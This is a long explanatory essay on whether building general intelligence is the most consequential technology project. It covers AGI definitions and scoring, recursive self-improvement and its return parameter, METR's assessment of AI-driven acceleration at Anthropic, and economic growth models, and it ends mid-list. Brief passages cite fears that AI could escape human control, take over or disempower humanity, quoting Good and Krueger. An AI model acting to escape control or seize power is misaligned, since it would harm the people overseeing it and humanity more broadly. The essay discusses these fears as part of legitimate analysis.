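# Is building general intelligence the most consequential technology project? The argument, and how AI researchers' belief in it has changed

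## What does it mean to call general intelligence the most consequential technology project?

Some AI researchers believe that building a machine with general intelligence, or making sure it goes well, matters more than any other technology project. They call such a machine artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, writing, planning and learning a new job. Several AI companies have announced that they intend to build one, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

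*Abundância ou catástrofe?* (Exame, 2026) reports a July 2026 post by Demis Hassabis, the neuroscientist who co-founded Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for its work on protein structure. He compared AGI with fire and electricity rather than with the internet or the mobile phone, and put its effect at perhaps ten times that of the Industrial Revolution, and ten times as fast. He had used the same figure at a summit in India that February, where he said the change would take a decade instead of a century, according to *World approaching a 'Threshold Moment' in AI with Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (The New Indian Express, 2026). The size of the Industrial Revolution has no agreed unit, so "ten times" is better read as a statement of conviction than as an estimate.

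### One belief, five claims

The belief bundles together claims that need different kinds of evidence:

1. Feasibility: people can build such a machine.
2. Reach: it would change nearly everything else that people do.
3. Rank: it would change more than any rival project, whether in energy, medicine or anything else.
4. Nearness: it will come soon enough to bear on what people should do now.
5. Vocation: a given person should therefore work on it.

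Someone can accept one of these claims but not the next. For instance, a machine could be feasible but have little reach. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that generality alone does not transform a society. The technology also has to keep improving, spread through the economy and prompt further inventions, as electricity did. Economists call such a technology a general-purpose technology.

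Calling AGI the most consequential technology project is a stronger claim than saying it will have far-reaching effects, and supporters of the claim often argue for something slightly different. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that he expects what people can do with AI to "dwarf" what they could do with steam engines or electricity. He and Hassabis are both comparing AI with past inventions, which doesn't settle whether AGI outranks the other things that engineers could be building today.

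None of the five claims settles whether the change would be good. David Scott Krueger, who heads the organisation Evitable, thinks AGI would be hugely consequential and is worried for that very reason. He told Scienceline, for *From AI to AGI* (2026), that people might lose control and that humanity could be disempowered. Other sceptics in the same article put AGI decades or even centuries away, if it comes at all. Someone with that view can accept the claims about reach and rank but reject the one about nearness. Similarly, a person in 1800 could have been right that powered flight would matter and still have had little reason to spend a career on it.

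In *Will artificial general intelligence really be the 'last invention'?*, carried by Arab News, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey grants that AGI may automate intelligence, make expertise cheaper and speed up experiments. But he rejects the mathematician I. J. Good's stronger claim that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make. Frey argues that discovery is limited by its weakest step. For example, a promising drug still has to pass clinical trials, be manufactured and win regulatory approval. He therefore expects people to keep taking part in discovery, even if AGI has a large effect on it.

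The case for working on AGI needs an extra premise, that one more person or company would improve the outcome. OpenAI supplied such a premise in its Charter, the 2018 statement of its principles. The company argued that it had to be at the cutting edge to influence AGI's effects, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". But the Charter also promised that if a safety-conscious project with sound values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. On that reasoning, the importance of AGI is not enough to determine which project someone should join, or whether a second competing project helps at all.

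### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technologies. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where human intelligence would otherwise be necessary. The computer scientist Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, did not know of that paper when he suggested the same phrase in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book, which Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin, came out in 2007. This history comes from *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote.

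Most researchers today use "AGI" in a sense close to Legg and Goertzel's, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Position* that this definition leaves two questions open, "what tasks?" and "which people?". Most of the later disagreement about AGI comes from different answers to them.

Several related terms set different thresholds. Superintelligence means a system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, whatever its design. Surveys of AI researchers also ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour, which is reached when machines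 could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents predict very different dates for these last two, even though they sound almost identical.

### Three definitions and how to score them

OpenAI's Charter has the best-known economic definition of general intelligence: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This requires both breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to do the work without constant direction. The Charter doesn't list the work, specify which humans to compare the systems with, or include a test. OpenAI has also used a looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", in *Our vision for the future of AGI*.

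"Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with a series of levels and rates systems on both performance and generality. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one (originally "Virtuoso") the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. To earn a level as a general system, an AI has to reach that standard on most cognitive tasks. The Go program AlphaGo was therefore rated Exceptional but narrow, while ChatGPT was placed at the lowest general level in September 2023.

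The framework sets a demanding standard because it compares systems with *skilled* adults. For English writing, that means only people who are literate and fluent in English. The framework is also unfinished, since Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark and declined to set the share of tasks a system must pass, though they expected it to be very high and probably below 100%. The review *Defining AI Agents* (2026) records Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that the framework classes every system as either narrow or general. They proposed five degrees of generality instead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that the choice of benchmarks, the certification of systems and any future revision all remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework, which is also building the systems.

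In October 2025, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and gave a way to score progress towards it. The score covers ten broad abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built by finding which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Testers measure each ability by adapting the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100% means AGI.

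| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

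The rows are more informative than the totals, which hide gaps such as GPT-5's full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new information over time. The equal weights reflect a choice to favour breadth, not evidence about how much each ability matters. A system with full marks on everything except memory storage would score 90%, but might still forget whatever it learned last week. Both models are also well behind those of late 2026, so the table shows how the method works and how far AI advanced in two years, not what current models can do.

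Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, do not give a total score. Their March 2026 proposal has its own list of ten faculties, including attention, metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking) and social cognition. Testers would give the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would then report, for each faculty, the percentage of those adults that the system beats. This is still a plan, and the profiles in the paper are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues think that existing tests leave large gaps, including in learning and attention.

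These differences matter for the five claims. A machine that beats the median school-leaver at problem solving may be far from beating the median chemist at chemistry. Hendrycks and colleagues say they measure "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". Their tests leave out specialised know-how, and a score is not a direct forecast of automation, so a system could reach 100% on their scale without showing that the claim about reach is true. OpenAI's definition is tied much more closely to reach, but Morris and colleagues point out that a system creates economic value only once people use it, and law or custom can delay the use of a technically capable machine. They would count what a system could do, whether or not it is deployed. They place OpenAI's threshold at about the Exceptional level, and think the Competent level is probably the best fit for many other definitions, including Legg's.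 Two researchers who both expect "AGI by 2030" may therefore be thinking of machines two levels apart.

### Is the goal too confused to guide research?

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has long argued that general intelligence does not exist, even in people. In his view, human minds are specialised for the problems that evolution and experience prepared them for, and they seem general only because people rarely notice the problems they cannot conceive of.

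In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) are concerned more with how a field chooses its goals than with what minds are like. They argue that a shared goal should be specific enough for researchers to tell whether they are getting closer, and should have been defended on its scientific, engineering or social merits. They think AGI meets neither condition. The shared word creates an "illusion of consensus" among people who want different things; "generality" alone has at least eight meanings in machine learning, from the variety of tasks to success on data that a model never saw in training. Commercial incentives can also determine the goal when merit should. Their example is the Charter's definition, which in their view reduces scientific, engineering and social questions to economic ones. They add that the communities AGI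 would affect have little say in the goal, citing a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft to treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. They also warn of "generality debt", in which builders who promise a tool that will do anything can put off deciding what it is for. They would prefer many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people.

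Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that Morris and colleagues had gone some way towards a better definition of AGI, but they don't think a better definition is enough. They argue that a single unifying goal still crowds out the variety they want, and that the term now carries so much cultural weight that even a careful definition will feed hype.

Events in September 2026 gave them some support. At the launch of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Only days earlier, Altman had reportedly dismissed AGI as "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer but 41.4% on one of automating multi-step workflows (Business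 Standard, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). Nobody can show from these results whether Brockman was right under the Charter's definition, because there is no agreed test of "most economically valuable work".

This is a good case against using AGI as a research target. It weakens the argument about consequences much less, because that argument needs only a system able to do most cognitive work. LeCun may well be correct that human intelligence is specialised, but the economy consists of tasks that people with those specialised minds can do, and a machine that covered the same range would matter just as much whether or not it was called general. The system doesn't have to be flawless either. Morris and colleagues observe that "broad but imperfect generality is impactful", since individual people are uneven too. People can disagree about when a system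 becomes general and still agree that it matters, as historians do about when the Industrial Revolution began.

The reply works better for some of the five claims than for others. The claims about reach and rank can hold even if the threshold is vague, but the claim about nearness needs a clear one, because a date means little until the forecaster has named the event. "Most cognitive work" also leaves out some work, which could take few hours but have a large effect. If Frey is right about weak links, the pace of invention may still depend on whoever does the last tenth of the work, even if a machine does the rest.

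## Why would general intelligence affect everything else?

The claim about reach starts from the idea that thinking is an ingredient in everything people make or plan. Supporters rarely set the whole argument out, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Every invention, plan and institution depends partly on how well somebody thinks, so intelligence is an input to all of them.
2. A machine with general intelligence could supply that input.
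3. People could copy such a machine, run it at high speed and upgrade it, none of which they can do with a human expert.
4. The supply of thinking would therefore grow enormously, and output would rise in every field where thinking is scarce.
5. AI research is one of those fields, so the machines would help to design better machines, which would be better still at designing the next ones.

The first four steps are enough to support the claim about reach. Electricity spread through every industry even though generators could not design other generators. Most of the disagreement is about the fifth step, which adds speed. In this step, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. AI researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. If it makes each advance come faster than the last, they call the result an intelligence explosion.

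### Good's argument, with its condition

I. J. Good set out the fifth step in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines, and Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

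Good's famous line about the last invention applies only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often leave out this condition. Frey's column in Arab News, for instance, ends the quotation just before those words. In the full sentence, Good described one good outcome and admitted that there could be others.

Good later stopped believing that the machine would benefit people, though he still believed it would change everything. The 1965 paper opened with the claim that human survival depended on building the machine early. In autobiographical notes from 1998, which James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good suspected that "survival" should have read "extinction", because competition between countries would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

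### Copies, speed and numbers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave support for the third premise in *Superintelligence* (2014). A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor of the time ran at about two billion cycles a second. This gap suggests that biology is nowhere near the limit, although it doesn't measure how much faster a machine would think, because a brain does a great deal in parallel. Software's owners can also edit it, copy it exactly and let the copies share what they learn. A human expert takes decades to raise and train, but another copy of a trained program needs only the chips to run it.

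Bostrom distinguished three ways machines could exceed people: by thinking faster, by being more numerous, or by thinking better. The argument can work with only the first two, which makes it easier to grasp. A million competent chemists working around the clock are easier to imagine than a mind as far above a chemist's as a chemist's is above a mouse's.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, based his version of the argument on how many people or AIs are producing ideas. His 2021 series *The Most Important Century* considers AI that could automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He noted that such AI might be narrower than AGI but would still be enough for his conclusion. For most of history, in his account, more people had more ideas, which led to more food and goods, which supported more people. This loop weakened once families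 no longer had more children as they grew richer. AI systems that do research could restore it, because the extra output would buy chips to run more of them.

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagined millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. By 2026, people were making similar claims about the near future of particular companies. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading AI lab's effective workforce will grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them machines, within a year or two.

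A headcount like that probably overstates the gain. A hundred thousand copies of one model have the same training and the same blind spots, so they are likely to duplicate each other's work in a way that a hundred thousand people would not. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes a similar point, that repetition and loss increase as a lab assigns more agents to a problem. It concludes that progress will be closer to linear than exponential, even though models become central to AI research.

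### What more intelligence cannot speed up

Hassabis's motto for DeepMind had two steps: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. The second step assumes that a shortage of intelligence is what holds everything else back. Amodei treated this as a question about marginal returns, meaning how much an extra unit of intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. He listed five things that it can't readily speed up:

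- The outside world has its own pace. Cells take time to divide, and factories take time to build.
- Some questions lack data. In particle physics, for example, cleverness is a poor substitute for a larger accelerator.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Laws, habits and people's willingness to change all slow things down.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

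Even so, Amodei guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, because all of these limits except physical laws loosen with time. Researchers can invent faster experiments, build better instruments or replace some animal studies with work on cells in a dish. He supported the tenfold figure with examples of past discoveries that a small number of people made and, in his view, could have made sooner. The figure is an informed guess that depends heavily on how quickly the limits loosen.

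Frey adds know-how to the list. He notes in Arab News that delegations from several countries travelled to study Henry Ford's factories in person, because no blueprint captured how the shop floor worked. He also argues that AGI would have to outperform people who are themselves using AGI. His example is the board game Go, where the best programs seemed unbeatable until researchers showed in 2023 that an amateur could reliably beat them by steering them into unfamiliar positions.

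These are good reasons to doubt that AGI would be the last invention. They are weaker reasons to doubt that it would affect everything else, because even a machine that only made people better at inventing would affect every field in which they invent. How much the remaining bottlenecks would hold back the wider economy is a separate and larger question.

### When would the loop speed itself up?

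I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion was certain once machines could design better machines, but it isn't, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. The outcome depends on whether the machines' design ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

Let r be the number of times that software efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort put into it so far doubles. Software efficiency here means how much AI work a given set of chips can do. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of chips stays fixed. Then:

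1. Doubling efficiency once requires total research effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the previous one.
3. After each doubling, the same chips do twice as much research per month.
4. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

If r is above 1, the doublings come faster and faster. If r is below 1, they slow down, even though AI is doing all the work. Here is the result when the first doubling takes 12 months:

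| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Years for all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16 | 22 | 29 | 39 | 9.9 |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 5.0 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 4.0 |

These values of r are illustrative. Taken literally, r = 1.2 would produce infinitely many doublings in a little over nine years. That is impossible for a real system, so r would have to fall as the software approached its limits. But five doublings would make software 32 times as efficient, and anyone trying to keep such systems under control would care a great deal whether that took four years or ten.

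Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, 2025) used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) put the equivalent quantity at about 1, on the grounds that the efficiency of AI algorithms and research effort, counting both people and chips, had each roughly tripled every year.

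Their estimate is sensitive to the yearly gain. Cunningham and colleagues also list studies that put this gain as low as 2.5-fold (for the first and largest stage of training, at the frontier) and as high as tenfold (for the whole process). If research effort still triples each year, those figures give an r of about 0.8 and 2.1 respectively. So researchers can't yet say with confidence whether r is above or below 1, which determines whether Good was right.

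### Do diminishing returns rule out an explosion?

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued that intelligence works only in a particular setting, with a particular body, education and culture. Most people with exceptionally high IQs achieve nothing exceptional, so in his view circumstances usually limit people before brainpower does. He also thinks that the intelligence that matters resides mainly in civilisation's books, tools and institutions. Science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments for making discoveries, but he saw it advancing at a roughly steady rate while the number of scientists grew exponentially.

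His point about civilisation can support the other side. He credits civilisation with most of the thinking, and a million copies of a capable machine would be more like a large addition to that civilisation than like a lone genius.

The comparison with science is also imperfect, because universities and governments had to train and pay for each new scientist. The number of researchers therefore never rose automatically with their results, as it would if software did the research.

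David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes a more systematic case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim, so its supporters owe strong evidence for the growth they assume. Two of his reasons for doubting that growth are especially relevant here:

- Good ideas become harder to find. Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.
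- Large increases in computing power have often bought only modest gains in performance, for instance in chess and weather forecasting.

The chip example is less damaging to the argument than it looks. Over those four decades, density doubled about 20 times, while the number of researchers doubled only about four times. If the chips had been doing the research, r would have been about 5, well above the threshold of 1 at which a loop speeds up. Chips may be an unusually favourable case. But r can stay above 1 even when diminishing returns are severe, so showing that ideas get harder to find doesn't rule out a loop that speeds up.

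Thorstad's second reason and the steady rate of progress Chollet describes both depend on the scale used. In chess, for example, a gain of 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so when the rating rises linearly, the odds rise exponentially. Intelligence has no known natural unit, so it is more useful to ask how much a given improvement in a model speeds up research, which is what the feedback condition depends on.

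Thorstad is on firmer ground about the burden of proof. With r this uncertain, neither side has earned Good's "unquestionably".

### Experiments, data and chips

The formula for r assumes that research speeds up in step with software. This assumption might fail if research needs something better software can't provide.

Chips for experiments are the most obvious possible bottleneck. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes many chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, while the rest went to experiments and other training that never reached a product. If a hundred thousand AI researchers have to queue for the same chips, most of them may add very little. Better researchers might get more out of each experiment, but the paper cites only one attempt to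 measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental computing, and it was inconclusive. Data could run short too. Matthew Barnett, co-founder of Mechanize, names both data and computing power as obstacles, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a real acceleration could stop. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process almost free, the total cost only halves. The same applies when a process is already close to its limit. Code that uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. They call the result a "growth spurt", and while it lasts, it could be hard to tell apart from the start of an explosion.

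One reply to the shortage of chips is that richer companies can buy more. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modelled that second loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to runaway growth within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as automation spread to new tasks quickly enough. The result depends heavily on that condition, and the simulation cannot show whether the real world meets it.

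### METR's study of Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had to judge this from public models and what the companies chose to reveal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the first detailed look by an outside group at how much AI was speeding up a leading lab. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

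The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. METR estimated the ratio of the new rate to the old at 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions, including different ways of estimating how hard the test questions are, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which would barely be an acceleration, to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

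Bot Mutiny reports that the ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer, which is another reason to treat the number with caution. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies'.

The estimated acceleration also depends on when it is assumed to have started. In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, forecastingaifutures describes an earlier Anthropic estimate in which growth rose by a factor of 1.86 if the trend broke at the model Claude Opus 4.5, but by 4.28 if it broke one model later. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump in spring 2026 and no lasting change of pace. The case for a sustained acceleration depends on internal models that outsiders can't test.

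METR then looked for the cause of the acceleration, and was confident that it was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the 1.9 and 80% figures are both right, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

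One researcher said in an interview that he now tries ideas he would once have skipped, because coding one up and getting the experiment to run no longer takes a day or two, 凤凰网 reports. Others hand ten ideas at a time to AI agents. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

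Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This is weak evidence because it comes from informal polls and interviews. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, the models were improving only about twice as fast. We would expect such a gap if experiments, chips or decisions about what to try next were limiting the pace.

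METR looked for such limits and saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding because, according to the extracts that thezvi quotes, it had changed its mind about the limits several times as it received more data.

Outsiders can check only part of the study, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the study harder to check, but said that publishing the details would show others how to go faster. The public curve of test scores supports the 1.9 figure, but the 80% figure rests mostly on METR's judgement of data that nobody else can see. Several forecasters still moved their dates earlier after the study.

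Anthropic had also set an early-warning threshold, the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it said its models had not reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already reached the threshold.

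The writer Benjamin Todd made a bolder projection by extending the trend in Anthropic's internal data on its AI research. In a post that thezvi quotes, he projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, and that the research would plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. This assumes that the last parts of research to be automated, such as choosing what to build, will be no harder to automate than the first.

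### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

If AI doubles the speed of a lab's researchers but gives no further speedup, progress continues at the new pace without setting off an intelligence explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point using a quantity like the reproduction number of an epidemic. If it is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI, and if it is below 1, the effects die away. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anybody notices an acceleration.

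Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate where things stand. They call the loop self-sustaining if AI progress would keep accelerating even with no growth in staff or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

- the return to research, which corresponds to r and which they set at about 1;
- how much research productivity rises when models become more capable;
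- how much more capable models become when software becomes more efficient.

They estimate the third from past data: a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With r at 1, research productivity therefore has to double for every 4.5 points, or rise about 15% per point. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they roughly estimate that it has actually risen 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a gain of 4.5 points raises research productivity by only about half. The loop exists, but it isn't yet strong enough to keep accelerating without more people and chips.

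Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and its result depends on the assumed rate of progress in algorithms. If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would drop from 15% to about 7% and the loop would already be self-sustaining. They also think the 9% has been rising. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill wrote that the evidence for any particular bottleneck was not overwhelming, and that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

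The paper predates METR's study, but the two findings are compatible. Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout the period METR examined, so a doubled pace can't show what would have happened without that growth. The two findings aren't fully independent evidence, since both Cunningham and Whitfill work at METR.

A self-sustaining loop in AI research would not guarantee faster progress in everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that other work requires. AI may improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding, much of mathematics and algorithm tuning. A lab's models could then improve quickly at designing their successors without improving any faster than before at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Epoch AI similarly warned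 that an earlier acceleration, which it dated to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, may have been smaller for tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Cunningham and colleagues think gains on easily checked tasks could eventually spill over to the rest, but their model does not predict when.

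## How large would the economic effect be, and how quickly would it spread?

Faster AI research would matter to most people only once it changed what they could make, buy or cure. Economists model the economic effect of AI in two different ways. In the first, AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. Firms adopt it and reorganise around it over decades, and output grows somewhat faster than it would have without AI. In the second, AI replaces workers, including researchers. The size of the workforce then depends on how many machines people build, so it can grow as fast as investment does, and economic growth can accelerate.

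The two models lead to very different futures. An economy that grows 2% a year doubles in 35 years. At 4% it doubles in 18 years, and at 30%, the usual threshold for "explosive growth", in under three.

History gives some support to the first model. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes an essay by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who studies long-run growth. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, with no visible change in the rate when electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics or the internet arrived. The rate is still about 2%, even though a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. But these inventions may well have kept growth from falling.

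Supporters of the second model can reply that none of those inventions could take over a person's whole job, let alone most people's jobs. Each one made workers more productive, but the number of workers still depended on births. We therefore can't learn much from the record since 1870 about a machine that removes that limit.

### Where growth comes from in Jones's model

Jones's growth model, which dates from 1995, contains an equation for the production of ideas. In its general form it is:

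dA/dt = q · S^λ · A^φ

- A is the stock of ideas, measured by how much people can produce with a given amount of labour and equipment.
- dA/dt is the rate at which new ideas arrive.
- S is the number of researchers.
- λ (lambda) shows how much researchers duplicate each other's work. At 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. Below 1, they overlap.
- φ (phi) shows how past ideas affect the search for new ones. If it is positive, old discoveries make new ones easier. If it is negative, people have already found the easy ones.
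- q is a constant that sets the scale.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets λ at 1 and φ at −2, based on evidence that ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of ideas, q · S / A³. To keep that rate steady, S has to grow three times as fast as A, so the number of researchers must grow by 3% a year to sustain 1% annual growth in ideas. In this model, long-run growth ultimately comes from having more people.

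Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, worked out what happens when machines do all the research. The stock of machines, K, takes the place of S:

dA/dt = q · K · A^φ

This small change restores the loop that Karnofsky described, because the extra output from new ideas pays for more machines to do research. Aghion and colleagues show that if φ is above zero, income in the model becomes infinite in a finite time. In reality, as with the software loop, growth would stop accelerating when it ran into a limit the model leaves out, such as land or energy.

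With φ at −2, replacing human researchers with machines is not enough to sustain the feedback loop. If people still make all the goods and the number of machine researchers doubles, ideas, and therefore output, would eventually be only about 25% higher than otherwise. That pays for about 25% more machines, not twice as many, so each round of the loop adds less than the one before.

The result changes if machines also make the goods. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, assume that output equals A · K^β, where β (beta) measures how much output rises with more machines when the stock of ideas is fixed. In Jones's notation, growth accelerates when λ/(1 − φ) + β is above 1. They put the first term at about 0.32 for the American economy, so β has to exceed 0.68. If β is 1, doubling the machines doubles output directly, and the extra research eventually raises it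 by another quarter. Output is then 2.5 times as large, which is more than enough to double the machines again.

When λ is 1, the term that Erdil and Besiroglu put at 0.32 is the economy-wide equivalent of r, which is around 1 for software. The feedback loop in AI research could therefore speed up by itself, while a similar loop in the rest of science would not. Explosive economic growth probably requires robots and factories as well as AI that can do research.

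In a middle case, machines take over research gradually. Each remaining human researcher can then concentrate on fewer tasks, and Aghion and colleagues show that this has the same effect as a growing number of researchers. If automation raised effective research effort by 3% a year on top of 3% growth in the number of researchers, ideas would grow by 2% a year instead of 1%. A single burst of automation would give the economy more ideas but leave its long-run growth rate unchanged, as long as φ is below 1.

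### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu do not rely only on research. They also ask how fast an economy could grow if technology stood still but people could build workers. The answer depends mainly on what a digital worker costs:

1. They take an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year.
2. At 2023 prices, a dollar's worth of AI hardware could do about 2 × 10^18 calculations a year.
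3. The hardware for one digital worker would therefore cost about $15,000.
4. In their model, growth exceeds 30% a year if this cost is below $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that people save and invest.
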